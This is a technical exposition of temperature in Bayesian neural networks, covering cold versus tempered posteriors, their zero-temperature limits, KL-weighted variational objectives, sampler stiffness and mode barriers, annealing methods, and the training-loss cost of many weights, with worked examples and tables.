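Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. At T = 0.5 the tempered values are 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68. To turn them into probabilities one has to divide by 0.68, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. In general, with class probabilities pₖ,

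pₖ^(1/T) = [pₖ^(1/T) / C(x, w)] × C(x, w), where C(x, w) = Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The factor in square brackets is a proper likelihood. It is the result of dividing the network's outputs by T and applying the softmax, so for T below 1 it is sharper than the original. But C depends on the weights, so dropping it would change the posterior.

Zhang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, moves C into the prior. The tempered posterior is then an ordinary posterior with the sharpened likelihood and a new prior proportional to p(w) Πᵢ C(xᵢ, w). The new prior favours weights that give confident predictions on the training inputs, whether they are right or wrong. For a ten-class problem at T = 0.5, C is 1 when the network puts all its probability on one class and 0.1 when it spreads it evenly, so a network that is undecided about a single training image has its prior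 density cut by a factor of 10. Cooling the whole posterior also raises p(w) to the power 1/T.

For Gaussian noise, the same calculation gives a constant C and a noise variance of Tσ². The thesis writes λ for 1/T and gives the variance as σ²/λ² in its regression example, but the algebra yields σ²/λ.

Zhang concludes from this result that tempered posteriors are fully Bayesian. This is formally correct, but the new prior depends on the training inputs. Adding unlabelled images changes it, so it does not describe a belief about the weights that someone could hold before seeing any images. Bayes' rule allows such a prior, but almost everyone who trains these networks assumes a prior that does not depend on the inputs. Adlam and colleagues are more cautious, saying that cold posteriors in classification do not always correspond to exact inference but may still reflect people's beliefs about reliable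 labels better than the standard model does.

When 1/T is a whole number S, Aitchison interprets C as the probability that S people labelling an image independently all agree. The image enters the data set only if they do. The probability that they all choose class k is pₖ^S, the tempered likelihood. With three labellers, two classes and p = 0.8 for "cat", they all say "cat" with probability 0.512 and agree with probability 0.52, so an agreed label is "cat" with probability 0.985.

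Aitchison shows that training with this last number, the sharpened softmax, is wrong when the disputed images have been thrown away. The labellers' agreement on the remaining images is itself evidence about the weights, because it suggests that those images lie far from a decision boundary. The full probability of an image and its label entering the data set is proportional to pₖ^S, with C included.

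Training with the sharpened softmax rescales the last layer's prior, which is different from tempering. Dividing the outputs by T is the same as dividing the last layer's weights by T, so the result is an ordinary posterior in which those weights have a prior standard deviation of s/T instead of s.

In classification, the choice between σ² and Tσ² corresponds to a choice between predicting with the plain softmax and the sharpened one. Under Aitchison's model, the sharpened softmax is right if the test images went through the same filter as the training images, and the plain softmax is right if they are unfiltered and one person labels each. Standard cold-posterior experiments train on filtered images and predict with the plain softmax.

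*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* offers another way to see what a temperature does to a classifier. Suppose that, before seeing a label, every set of class probabilities for an image is equally plausible. After one label, the expected probability of the observed class is 2/(number of classes + 1), which is about 2% for 100 classes. Tempering changes it to

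(1 + 1/T) / (number of classes + 1/T)

Under a uniform prior over class probabilities, a single observed label at T = 0.01 gives its class a predictive probability of 50.5% with 100 classes and 92% with 10. The temperature here expresses how reliable a label is, as σ does in regression. The numbers differ for a real network because the prior on its weights does not make all class probabilities equally plausible.

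Adlam and colleagues measured a similar effect in a two-class Gaussian-process model with a wide prior. Under the model, two labels for the same input had a 2% chance of disagreeing at T = 1 and about a 0.4% chance at T = 0.01. They also found that lower temperatures improved a Gaussian-process classifier's accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10. In neural networks, however, Izmailov and colleagues found no cold posterior effect without data augmentation.

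### The limit of zero temperature

As T goes to zero, a cold posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest energy U, which is the posterior mode and the target of training with weight decay. This happens because the ratio of the densities at two settings w₁ and w₂ is exp(−(U(w₁) − U(w₂))/T), which goes to zero whenever w₁ has the higher energy. If several minima tie exactly, each gets a share of the probability in proportion to 1/√det A, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of U at that minimum, so broad minima get more than sharp ones. Many ties come from swapping hidden units, which does not change the network's function.

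A tempered posterior shrinks to the weights with the highest likelihood. In a network with more weights than observations these usually form a continuous set, and the prior still has a say in which of them are probable. Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, study this limit, although they call it the cold posterior. In regression the limiting density on the set of perfect fits is proportional to

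p(w) / √det(JJᵀ)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. The determinant enters because the set of nearly perfect fits is thinner where the outputs change quickly with the weights. In a linear model J is constant, and the limit is simply the prior restricted to the best-fitting weights.

The difference between the cold and tempered limits shows up in the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with N(0, 1) priors on the weights, σ = 1 and a single observation y = 1 at x = (1, 1). The cold limit is the single point (1/3, 1/3), which predicts 2/3 at the training input because the prior still shrinks the weights towards zero. The tempered limit is a Gaussian distribution along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, centred on (0.5, 0.5), and it predicts exactly 1 at the training input. For a new input (1, 0), the prediction is w₁, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation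 of 0.71 in the tempered limit. The cold limit predicts 1/3 there, with no epistemic uncertainty.

In classification, no finite weights maximise the likelihood if the network can classify every training example correctly, because scaling up the outputs always brings the probabilities of the correct classes closer to 1. With one weight, a N(0, 1) prior and one positive example at x = 1, the mode of the tempered posterior is 0.40 at T = 1, 3.36 at T = 0.01 and 7.23 at T = 0.0001. It grows without limit as T approaches 0, while the cold posterior's mode stays at 0.40.

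Hodgkinson and colleagues give the likelihood and the prior separate temperatures and point out that the result depends on how they go to zero. In the two-weight model, let the noise variance be γ and the prior variance τ. The posterior mode has both weights equal to

τ / (γ + 2τ)

If γ goes to zero first, the mode moves to (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, and shrinking τ afterwards collapses the posterior onto that point. If γ and τ shrink together from the same value, the mode stays at (1/3, 1/3), the cold limit. If τ goes to zero first, the mode moves to (0, 0) and the data have no influence. So "zero-temperature limit" is ambiguous unless we also specify what happens to the prior.

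### A weight on the KL term

In variational inference a temperature usually appears as a weight on the Kullback–Leibler term. The ELBO is the average log likelihood under q minus KL(q‖p), the divergence of q from the prior. Many implementations maximise

average of log p(data | w) under q − T × KL(q‖p)

This is likelihood tempering. To see why, write out the divergence from q to the tempered posterior:

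KL(q‖p_tempered) = KL(q‖p) − (1/T) × average of log p(data | w) under q + constant

Multiplying this divergence by T gives the negative of the weighted objective plus a constant, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the objective for any family of q. With Gaussian noise and fixed σ, weighting the KL term by T fits q to the posterior for noise variance Tσ².

Targeting the cold posterior requires a different objective:

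−(average of U(w) under q) + T × entropy of q

Here T multiplies only the entropy, while a weight on the KL term also weakens the prior. In the one-weight example, a Gaussian q can match the posterior exactly. A KL weight of 0.01 gives a mean of 0.9995, and T = 0.01 gives a mean of 0.952.

The averaging mistake from the previous section can happen here too. If the loss is the average negative log likelihood plus β × KL, then T = nβ. With n = 50,000 images, β = 1 gives T = 50,000 and an approximate posterior that barely differs from the prior. The ordinary posterior, T = 1, needs β = 0.00002.

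For T below 1, the weighted objective is no longer a lower bound on the original model's log evidence, so it is unsuitable for comparing values of σ in that model. Zhang's thesis shows that, up to scaling and a constant, it is still an ELBO for the model with the sharpened likelihood and input-dependent prior.

KL annealing gradually raises the KL weight from 0 to 1 during training. If the weight ends at 1 and training continues long enough, the target is the ordinary posterior, and the early values affect only the path to it. If the weight stops at 0.1, the target is a tempered posterior with T = 0.1.

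### Rescaling after training

"Temperature" can also refer to an adjustment to a finished model's predictions, which leaves the target distribution unchanged. The best-known example is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a single number, chosen to minimise NLL on validation data, and doesn't change the weights or weight samples.

For regression, Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, train on 80% of the data, then multiply the whole predictive variance, including the noise, by a factor between 0 and 1 that minimises NLL on a 10% validation set. For classification, they fit a separate factor for the output variance of each class. They call this tempering and refer to Wenzel and colleagues, who instead changed the temperature of the sampler.

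In exact Gaussian-process regression, Wild and colleagues' variance factor and Adlam and colleagues' temperature give identical predictions, since both multiply the variance and leave the mean unchanged. The best factor is the same average of eᵢ²/vᵢ (up to their limit of 1). The two methods differ in a neural network, because cooling makes the sampler draw different weights, which can change the average prediction and the accuracy. Each new T also needs another run, whereas rescaling the variance needs none and cannot change the predicted mean.

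Temperature scaling can change a Bayesian classifier's decisions if it is applied to each sampled network before averaging. Suppose three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.58, so the prediction is "cat". Dividing the same networks' outputs by 0.2 before the softmax gives probabilities of about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12. Their average is 0.41, so the prediction becomes "not cat". Dividing the log of the averaged probabilities by 0.2 before a softmax instead raises 0.58 to 0.84 and cannot reverse a decision.

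## What fails when the noise scale or temperature is too small

When the noise scale or temperature is too small, the posterior fits random error in the data and understates uncertainty, even with a perfect sampler. The target distribution also becomes narrow in some directions and breaks into separate regions, so samplers need many more steps to explore it. This slowdown occurs even when the small value is correct, for example when the measurements are that precise.

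### Fitting the noise

In the one-weight model from the previous sections, 100 observations have squared inputs that sum to 20. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 1, the least-squares estimate typically misses the true weight by 1/√20, or 0.22. Assuming σ = 0.1 gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.022, and the 95% interval contains the true weight only about 16% of the time. More data does not improve this coverage, because the error and the posterior standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

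This example has enough data that the estimate itself barely depends on σ. Too small a σ harms the estimate more in directions where the data are weak. Suppose the squared inputs for some weight sum to only 0.1, and its true value comes from the N(0, 1) prior. The least-squares estimate then has a typical error of 3.2. The correct σ of 1 shrinks that estimate to 9% of its value, while σ = 0.1 keeps 91% of it, most of which is noise. The table compares several settings, averaged over the true weight and the noise.

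| Setting | Typical error of the posterior mean | Reported posterior standard deviation | Expected NLL of a new observation at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 (correct) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| σ = 0.1 | 2.88 | 0.30 | 45.7 |
| Tempered likelihood, T = 0.01, σ = 1 in predictions | 2.88 | 0.30 | 5.21 |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.01, σ = 1 in predictions | 0.95 | 0.095 | 1.87 |

With σ = 0.1, the error is almost three times that of ignoring the data and guessing zero. A tempered likelihood at T = 0.01 gives the same distribution over the weight and therefore the same error, although its wider predictive noise reduces the penalty for that error. Cooling the whole posterior makes the model overconfident about the mean without changing it.

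The cold posterior's penalty looks small because only one weak direction affects the prediction. If the output depends on 20 such weights, each with an input of 1, the expected NLL is 2.9 for the correct posterior and 9.1 for the cold one. A network can have thousands of weakly informed directions. A network that learns σ during training can also make σ too small on its own, because its training residuals shrink as it fits more noise.

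### Networks that fit noisy labels exactly

Fitting every noisy label does not always ruin a classifier. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) analyse networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They label the inputs with a small "teacher" network and flip a fraction ε of the labels at random. They then draw a larger network uniformly from all those that reproduce every training label, including the flipped ones. This uniform distribution is the zero-temperature limit of a tempered posterior whose energy is the number of training mistakes.

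If the flips are independent of the inputs, the expected error on new noisy labels approaches

2ε(1 − ε)

With 10% of the labels flipped, the random network's error on noisy test labels is 18%, compared with 10% for the teacher itself and 50% for random guessing. Against clean labels, the random network is wrong about 10% of the time. Copying the label of a very similar training example gives the same formula, because the copied label and the test label disagree when exactly one of them has flipped. "Tempered" in the paper's title means that the damage is moderate and does not refer to temperature.

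The proof shows that a network can fit the noise without using many weights. One part of the network reproduces the teacher, and another part memorises the flips with roughly H(ε) weights per training example, where H is the entropy of a flip in bits. For ε = 0.1 that is 0.47 weights per example. Each neuron also has a scaling factor that can be zero, which switches the neuron off and lets its incoming weights take any value. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the data in this way, so a random draw is reasonably likely to produce such a network. If the flips depend on the inputs, Harel and colleagues prove only an upper bound, which is about 28% for ε = 0.1.

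The theorem requires at least 16 layers, and hidden layers wider than the number of examples raised to the power 3/4. For 50,000 examples that is more than 3,300 neurons per layer before logarithmic factors, and Harel and colleagues accept that this may be impractical for real data. The theorem also covers only the error rate of a single random network. These networks output only 0 or 1, so each one assigns the same confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones. A network can therefore have a moderate error rate and a terrible NLL.

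### Why a small noise scale slows the sampler

Suppose the one-weight model gains a second weight whose input is always zero, so the data say nothing about it. Both weights have prior variance 1. The curvature of the energy, its second derivative, is 20/σ² + 1 for the informed weight and 1 for the other. The ratio of the two is

1 + 20/σ²

which is 21 at σ = 1, 2,001 at σ = 0.1 and 200,001 at σ = 0.01. A target with a large ratio is called stiff. The sampler has to take steps small enough for the narrow direction and then travel the full width of the wide one.

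HMC simulates the motion of its puck with the leapfrog method. With step size δ, momentum p and energy U, one step is

w′ = w + δp − (δ²/2) ∇U(w)

p′ = p − (δ/2) [∇U(w) + ∇U(w′)]

For a single weight with energy aw²/2, the gradient is aw, so each step multiplies the pair (w, p) by a fixed 2 × 2 matrix. Its determinant is 1 and its trace is 2 − aδ². Repeated multiplication by such a matrix stays bounded only if the trace lies between −2 and 2, which requires

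δ < 2/√a

The HMC step size must be less than twice the posterior standard deviation in the narrowest direction. A step 10% above this limit makes the simulated position grow by a factor of about 2.4 per step, or about 7,000 in ten steps, and HMC then rejects the proposal.

The uninformed weight has a standard deviation of 1 and oscillates with a period of 2π. After a quarter of a period, π/2, its position no longer depends on where it started. Covering that time at the largest stable step size takes (π/4)√a steps, so the number of steps per trajectory grows with the square root of the ratio a.

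Langevin dynamics is affected much more. Its step size must be below 2/a, and it moves through the wide direction as a slow random walk, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio itself. The last column of the table gives the number of steps until the correlation with the starting value falls to about 37%. It assumes a step size of 0.2/a, which makes the variance of the informed weight 11% too large.

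| σ | Curvature ratio | Largest stable leapfrog step | Fewest leapfrog steps per trajectory | Langevin steps to forget the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.44 | 4 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 2,001 | 0.045 | 36 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 200,001 | 0.0045 | 352 | 1,000,000 |

Practical HMC runs use more leapfrog steps than the stability limit requires, because the simulation is inaccurate near that limit. For a neural network, each step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

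Cooling the whole posterior multiplies both curvatures by 1/T, so their ratio stays at 21 for σ = 1 and the posterior gets no stiffer. The sampler needs smaller steps but has less distance to cover. Strengthening the likelihood while the prior stays fixed, through either a smaller σ or a tempered likelihood, does make the posterior stiffer.

One remedy is to give the puck a different mass in each direction. If each mass equals the curvature in its direction, the puck oscillates at the same rate in every direction and the ratio no longer matters. This works well for a posterior that is close to Gaussian, but less well for a neural network, because the curvature changes from place to place and masses suited to one region can be wrong for the next.

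Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022) ran into slow sampling in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, where they tested a theory of networks with finite width. They sampled with Langevin dynamics at T = 0.001 because the theory's predictions are simplest at zero temperature. Their energy is half the summed squared error and their prior does not change with T, so this is ordinary Bayesian inference with σ = 0.032. The chains needed between 100,000 and a million steps to settle, even though the task was only to separate two classes of images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, with at most a few thousand training images.

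The size of that number is not surprising. Pacelli and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, which corresponds to δ = 0.000001 in the Langevin formula used here. If the prior variance is 1, the influence of the starting value on a weight that the data do not constrain takes about 1/δ, or a million, steps to fade. After a chain had settled, they still waited 10,000 steps between samples in one set of experiments, and averaged over 450 samples.

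Some researchers want a very low temperature because it defines the quantity they are measuring. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies how many directions in weight space the data constrain. To estimate this number for a trained network, one samples weights near the trained values, using a Gaussian of radius r around them and an inverse temperature τ. If the loss has curvature μ in some direction, that direction contributes

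½ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

to the estimate. This approaches ½ when the data constrain the direction strongly and 0 when they do not. The estimate therefore counts a weakly curved direction only if τr² is large, and that makes the target stiff. For example, a direction with μ = 0.01 reaches half its full contribution at τr² = 100. If another direction has μ = 100, the target's curvature there is then about 5,000 times its curvature in the first direction.

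In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tried this on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. With the usual radius, Langevin sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. When the radius was small enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the Gaussian around the trained weights. They therefore changed one component of the network at a time and kept the samples inside a region that preserves the predictions. They also computed the curvatures directly, which gives the quadratic part of the estimate at every temperature.

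### Barriers between modes

A network's energy has many minima, and a sampler moving between them may have to climb over a barrier. If the barrier is ΔU higher than the minimum, the density at the top is lower by a factor of

exp(−ΔU/T)

For a barrier of ΔU = 5, the factor exp(−ΔU/T) is 0.0067 at T = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at T = 0.1. Lowering σ also shrinks this factor, because it raises the part of the barrier that comes from the data. If the squared error must rise by 10 between two solutions, this part is 5 at σ = 1 and 500 at σ = 0.1.

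HMC needs enough momentum to cross an energy barrier, though it doesn't have to climb by a series of unlikely random steps. In one dimension, a sampler at the bottom of a well crosses a barrier of height 5 only if its kinetic energy exceeds 5. At temperature T, the momentum has variance T, so a random draw is large enough about once in 640 attempts at T = 1 and about once in 10²³ attempts at T = 0.1. These figures are pessimistic for a real network, where the sampler can sometimes go around the barrier.

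Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) tested HMC over a wide range of temperatures in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*. Their network has 1,000 inputs, each feeding one of 50 hidden units, and only the 1,000 input weights are trainable. They gave it 1,800 random inputs with random yes-or-no labels, which is close to the most that gradient descent could fit without errors. They started several chains from different trained solutions and measured the cosine similarity between sampled weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. If a chain no longer depends on its starting point, its samples should be no more similar to each other than to samples from other chains.

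| Temperature | What the chains did |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Samples from one chain had a similarity close to 1, samples from different chains about 0.63. Each chain stayed near its start. |
| 0.18 to 180 | Similarity was about 0.6 both within and between chains. The chains mixed easily, but the networks misclassified up to about 30% of the training examples. |
| Above 180 | The momenta were so large that HMC needed very small steps to simulate the motion accurately. |

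The ordinary posterior, at T = 1, is in the easy range. With only 200 training examples, the chains never froze, even at T = 0.0006, so the temperature at which chains freeze depends on how tightly the data constrain the network. Random labels are also an unusually hard task, though Zambon and colleagues report that early experiments on real data gave similar results.

They also found low-energy, winding paths between two trained solutions, although straight lines between them crossed high barriers. They found these paths with a modified sampler that runs two copies of the network from different solutions and penalises any move that takes them further apart. The copies met without making a single training error on the way. So ordinary HMC probably failed partly because the passages are narrow and hard to find, which can trap a cold chain even when the energy along them is low.

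Some barriers do no harm, because they separate copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) shows, in a theory of very wide networks with sigmoidal or ReLU units, that high barriers can isolate such copies from each other at low temperature.

They confirmed this by sampling networks with one hidden layer of 500 units, trained on 500 examples in three classes. In the ReLU network, three units, one per class, carried the class information and kept these roles throughout sampling. In the sigmoidal network, large groups of units shared a role, and each unit's output weights stayed near one of a few values. Linear networks did not freeze.

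A chain stuck in one of these copies makes the same predictions as a chain stuck in another. A convergence check on individual weights can therefore fail even when the chains agree on every prediction, so checking the predictions is more useful. But if the chains settle on different functions, they have not converged, and running each one for longer may not fix this.

### Annealing

Annealing varies the temperature to help the sampler reach a fixed target. The sampler starts at a high temperature, where barriers are low, and gradually moves to the desired one. A common path goes through tempered posteriors, with β = 1/T rising from 0 (the prior, which is easy to sample) to 1 (the ordinary posterior). The sampler takes some steps at each stage and keeps only the samples from the last one, so the final temperature sets the target, as in KL annealing. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method,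 keeps cooling towards T = 0 and returns a single setting of the weights.

Slow cooling alone does not guarantee the right proportion of samples in each mode. Suppose mode A has ten times the volume of mode B, but B is lower in energy by 2. The ratio of B's probability to A's is exp(2/T)/10, so B should receive 42% of the samples at T = 1. If the chains can no longer cross between the modes below T = 4, they keep the proportions they had at that temperature, and only 14% end up in B.

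Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for this with weights. It moves a population of networks, called particles, along the path together. When β increases, it multiplies each particle's weight by the likelihood raised to the increase in β. It then copies particles with large weights and drops those with small ones. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

effective sample size = 1 / Σⱼ Wⱼ²

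where the Wⱼ are the weights, scaled to sum to 1. Ten particles with equal weights give 10, and if one particle has nearly all the weight, the result is close to 1.

In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised β from 0 to 1 for image classifiers. The effective sample size consistently fell to 1, so a single network determined the whole result. The size of the training set, which was 45,000 images for CIFAR-10, helps explain this. If one network's average log likelihood per image is 0.001 higher than another's, the difference over the full set is 45, which makes its likelihood about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as large.

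Part of the problem may be the weight update. As printed, it multiplies each weight by the full likelihood at every iteration, or by the likelihood raised to 1/T in the tempered version. The standard method instead raises the likelihood to the power of the small increase in β. Even the standard method needs many stages for a large model. If the data inform d directions and the posterior is roughly Gaussian, β can grow by a factor of only about 1 + 1.2/√d per stage while the effective sample size stays above half the number of particles. For d = 10,000, going from β = 0.001 to β = 1 takes about 590 stages.

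Millard and colleagues instead set T to the number of training images, which keeps the weights nearly equal. A temperature of 45,000 is extremely warm, although they call this a "cold posterior", and the resulting target barely differs from the prior. On CIFAR-10 this setting gave an NLL of 0.309, against 0.429 for the ordinarily trained networks and 0.440 for the sampler at T = 1. These gains are weak evidence about the warm target, because the sampler started from trained networks and ran for only 50 iterations. Millard and colleagues stopped it early because the validation loss could get worse in longer runs, as one would expect if the particles were slowly drifting from the trained networks towards the prior.

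Parallel tempering avoids a one-way path by running several chains at once, each at its own fixed temperature. From time to time it proposes swapping the weights of two chains and accepts with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U(w₁) − U(w₂))])

For example, if the chain at T = 1 has energy 100 and the chain at T = 2 has energy 103, they swap states with probability 0.22. The warm chain can cross barriers, and swaps transfer the states it reaches to the cold chain, while the samples at T = 1 still follow the ordinary posterior. The temperatures must be close enough for the chains' energies to overlap, so large networks need many chains.

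Annealing and parallel tempering help the sampler cross barriers, but the last stage is as stiff as before. In the two-weight example with σ = 0.1, the curvature ratio is still 2,001 when β reaches 1. Neither method can correct a wrong σ.

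## What fails when the noise scale or temperature is too large

When the noise scale or the temperature is too large, the sampler moves freely and the convergence checks pass, but the predictions are poor. The data have too little influence, so the sampled networks stay close to the prior. Their average follows the data only weakly, and the predicted spread is much wider than the actual errors.

### Easy sampling of the wrong target

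In the two-weight example from the previous section, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest falls from 2,001 at σ = 0.1 to 1.2 at σ = 10, so one step size suits both directions. Barriers between modes also shrink. A rise of 10 in the squared error adds 500 to the energy barrier at σ = 0.1 but only 0.05 at σ = 10. The chains cross these barriers easily and agree with one another because they have all converged to a target distribution that hardly depends on the data.

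The mean function suffers unevenly. Along a direction with data strength h (the summed squared change in output per unit of movement), the posterior mean keeps a fraction

h / (h + σ²/s²)

of the least-squares value. With s = 1, a direction with h = 1,000 keeps 99.9% at σ = 1 and 91% at σ = 10. A direction with h = 10 keeps 91% at σ = 1 and only 9% at σ = 10. The model loses the patterns with the least support first, so the fitted curve often looks too smooth.

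A warm posterior, in which both the log likelihood and the log prior are divided by a large T, fails differently. It keeps the same modes but spreads out around them. In directions that the data do not constrain, the standard deviation grows from the prior's s to s√T, which is ten times larger at T = 100. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, making every weight ten times larger makes the output a thousand times larger, so functions sampled from the warm posterior can have far larger outputs than functions drawn from the prior.

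If the temperature T is too high, the likelihood becomes so weak that the prior noticeably biases the posterior mean. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) analyzes this effect for models with a fixed number of parameters and a tempered likelihood. In its ridge regression example, the prior shifts the mean by an amount of order T/n, while the ordinary sampling error is of order 1/√n, so the shift is negligible only if T is well below √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 observations. When T is of order n, the whole data set has about the weight of one observation, and the posterior generally stops concentrating around the best fit. A network has many directions in parameter space that the data barely constrain, and the prior shrinks the mean along those directions at much lower temperatures.

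Held-out NLL penalises excess width far less than overconfidence, as the example in the first section showed. Someone who tunes σ by checking for very high NLL values will therefore tend to choose a σ that is too large.

### What many weights cost

Each sampled network fits the training data worse than the best fit does, and with many weights the gap can be large. Near a minimum, the energy is approximately

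U(w) = U_min + ½ Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ²

where zⱼ is the distance from the minimum along direction j and aⱼ is the curvature there. The target density is proportional to exp(−U/T), so zⱼ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance T/aⱼ. The average energy in that direction is then

½ aⱼ × T/aⱼ = T/2

Where the energy is steeper, the samples stay closer to the minimum, so the curvature cancels. This is the equipartition theorem from physics, which LaMont and Wiggins (2017) apply to Bayesian models in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*.

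If the data fix a direction much more firmly than the prior does, nearly all of its T/2 appears in the training loss. With p such directions and n examples, the average training loss per example exceeds the minimum by

pT / (2n)

For p = 100,000 and n = 50,000, this is 1 nat (the unit of NLL when the logarithm is natural) at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 0.01. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a probability of 0.37 for the correct class, so a classifier whose best fit is nearly perfect would look hesitant on its own training set. (A classifier can have more such directions than examples, since one image with ten possible classes can constrain up to nine.)

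For regression the extra loss is an extra squared error divided by 2σ². At T = 1 the mean squared residual therefore rises by

pσ² / n

Suppose the targets are standardised, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and p is half of n. The samples have an extra mean squared residual of 0.005 if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.7, it is 0.245, which is about a quarter of the variance of the targets.

Some of this excess is appropriate, because the best fit has absorbed part of the noise and even the true function has a higher training loss. In linear regression with p weights, the true function's sum of squared residuals is higher than the best fit's by pσ² on average, where σ is the true noise standard deviation. A posterior sample at T = 1 has the same average excess when the likelihood uses the correct σ and the prior is weak. The excess is a fault when the data are cleaner than the likelihood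 assumes, which may also be the case for a softmax classifier trained on carefully checked labels.

### Where the quadratic picture stops

The rule overstates the loss once the prior dominates. The table shows how much the sum of squared residuals exceeds its minimum in the earlier one-weight model, which has 100 observations, a least-squares weight of 1 and a N(0, 1) prior. Predicting zero everywhere would give an excess of 20.

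| σ | Excess predicted by the rule (σ²) | Average excess of a sampled function | Excess of the averaged function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 30.6 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 39.9 | 19.9 |

The sampled function's excess levels off at 40, the average for a draw from the prior. This is twice as bad as predicting zero, because a random function misses the signal and also adds error of its own. LaMont and Wiggins describe the same effect in reverse, in which parameters constrained by the prior begin to contribute as data accumulate, much as some motions of a molecule contribute to its heat capacity only above a certain temperature.

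The curvature along a direction can also be zero. If the energy grows as |z|ᵏ instead of z², the same calculation gives T/k, so a direction with a quartic minimum adds T/4. Neural networks have many such flat places. For example, if the network f = w₁w₂x should output zero and either weight is zero, the other can take any value without changing the function. This network is singular. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) defines a singular model as one in which different parameter values give the same predictions, possibly with directions in which the likelihood is flat. With plenty of data, this pair of weights adds about T/2 in total, instead of the T that two quadratic directions would add.

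Singular learning theory replaces half the number of weights with the learning coefficient. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the average summed loss at T = log n, which is 10.8 for 50,000 examples, exceeds its minimum by the learning coefficient times log n, to leading order. The estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) uses this relation to estimate the coefficient from the rise in loss among samples near the trained weights.

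For real networks the coefficient seems to be far below half the number of weights. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) estimated a related quantity, which also equals p/2 in the quadratic case, at 5,805 ± 1,145 for a Wide-ResNet image classifier with 298,542 weights on CIFAR-10. Half the number of weights would give an excess of 3 nats per example at T = 1 with 50,000 images, while the paper's estimate gives 0.12. The estimate comes from how the held-out loss of trained networks falls with more data, not from posterior samples, and the paper's two MNIST estimates have errors almost as large as the estimates themselves. Still, the Wide-ResNet estimate suggests that the 100,000 directions in the example above are too many for a network of that size.

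Near a perfect fit, a softmax loss also differs from a quadratic because it flattens towards zero on one side and rises roughly linearly on the other. The curvature at the best fit is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss increases away from it.

### What averaging recovers

A Bayesian prediction averages over many posterior samples, which cancels much of their individual error. The table shows the expected excess NLL over the true function at a new input, for linear regression with the correct σ, a weak prior and a whole-posterior temperature T. The predictive noise variance is σ², and u is the ratio of the best fit's sampling variance at that input to the noise variance. This ratio is roughly p/n when n is much larger than p.

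| u | Best fit alone | One sample, T = 1 | Average, T = 1 | One sample, T = 10 | Average, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 5.50 | 0.79 |

With u = 0.01, averaging removes nearly all the damage from a temperature of 10. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, for tempered likelihoods, the temperature has no meaningful effect on the averaged predictions once the sample is large enough for the posterior to concentrate. With u = 1, however, the average at T = 10 is worse than the best fit alone, because the predicted variance is far too large.

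These figures assume an average over enough samples. The mean of M independent samples has 1/M of the variance of a single sample, so with ten samples a tenth of the variance remains.

Averaging does not undo shrinkage because all samples share it. In the one-weight table above, at σ = 10, averaging reduces the excess from 30.6 to 13.9, and the remaining 13.9 comes entirely from the shrunken mean.

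For classifiers, averaging helps where the samples disagree. If three sampled networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, their average NLL is 1.26, while the NLL of the averaged probability is 0.73. But if every network gives the correct one of ten classes probability 0.37 and each of the others 0.07, averaging changes nothing. Accuracy is perfect because the correct class has the highest probability, but the NLL stays at about 1 nat. Accuracy alone is therefore not always enough to detect a posterior that is too warm.

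### The argument that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting

Zhang argues in the thesis that a cold posterior effect can only occur when the ordinary posterior underfits. Let L(w) be the summed negative log likelihood, and let β = 1/T be the power on the likelihood. Differentiating the average of L over the tempered posterior gives

d(average L)/dβ = −(variance of L over the posterior)

Because a variance cannot be negative, cooling always lowers the average training loss, unless L is the same for all plausible weights. If there is also a cold posterior effect, meaning that the held-out NLL falls when β rises slightly above 1, then the slightly colder posterior has both a lower training loss and a lower held-out loss than the ordinary posterior. Zhang therefore calls the ordinary posterior underfitted.

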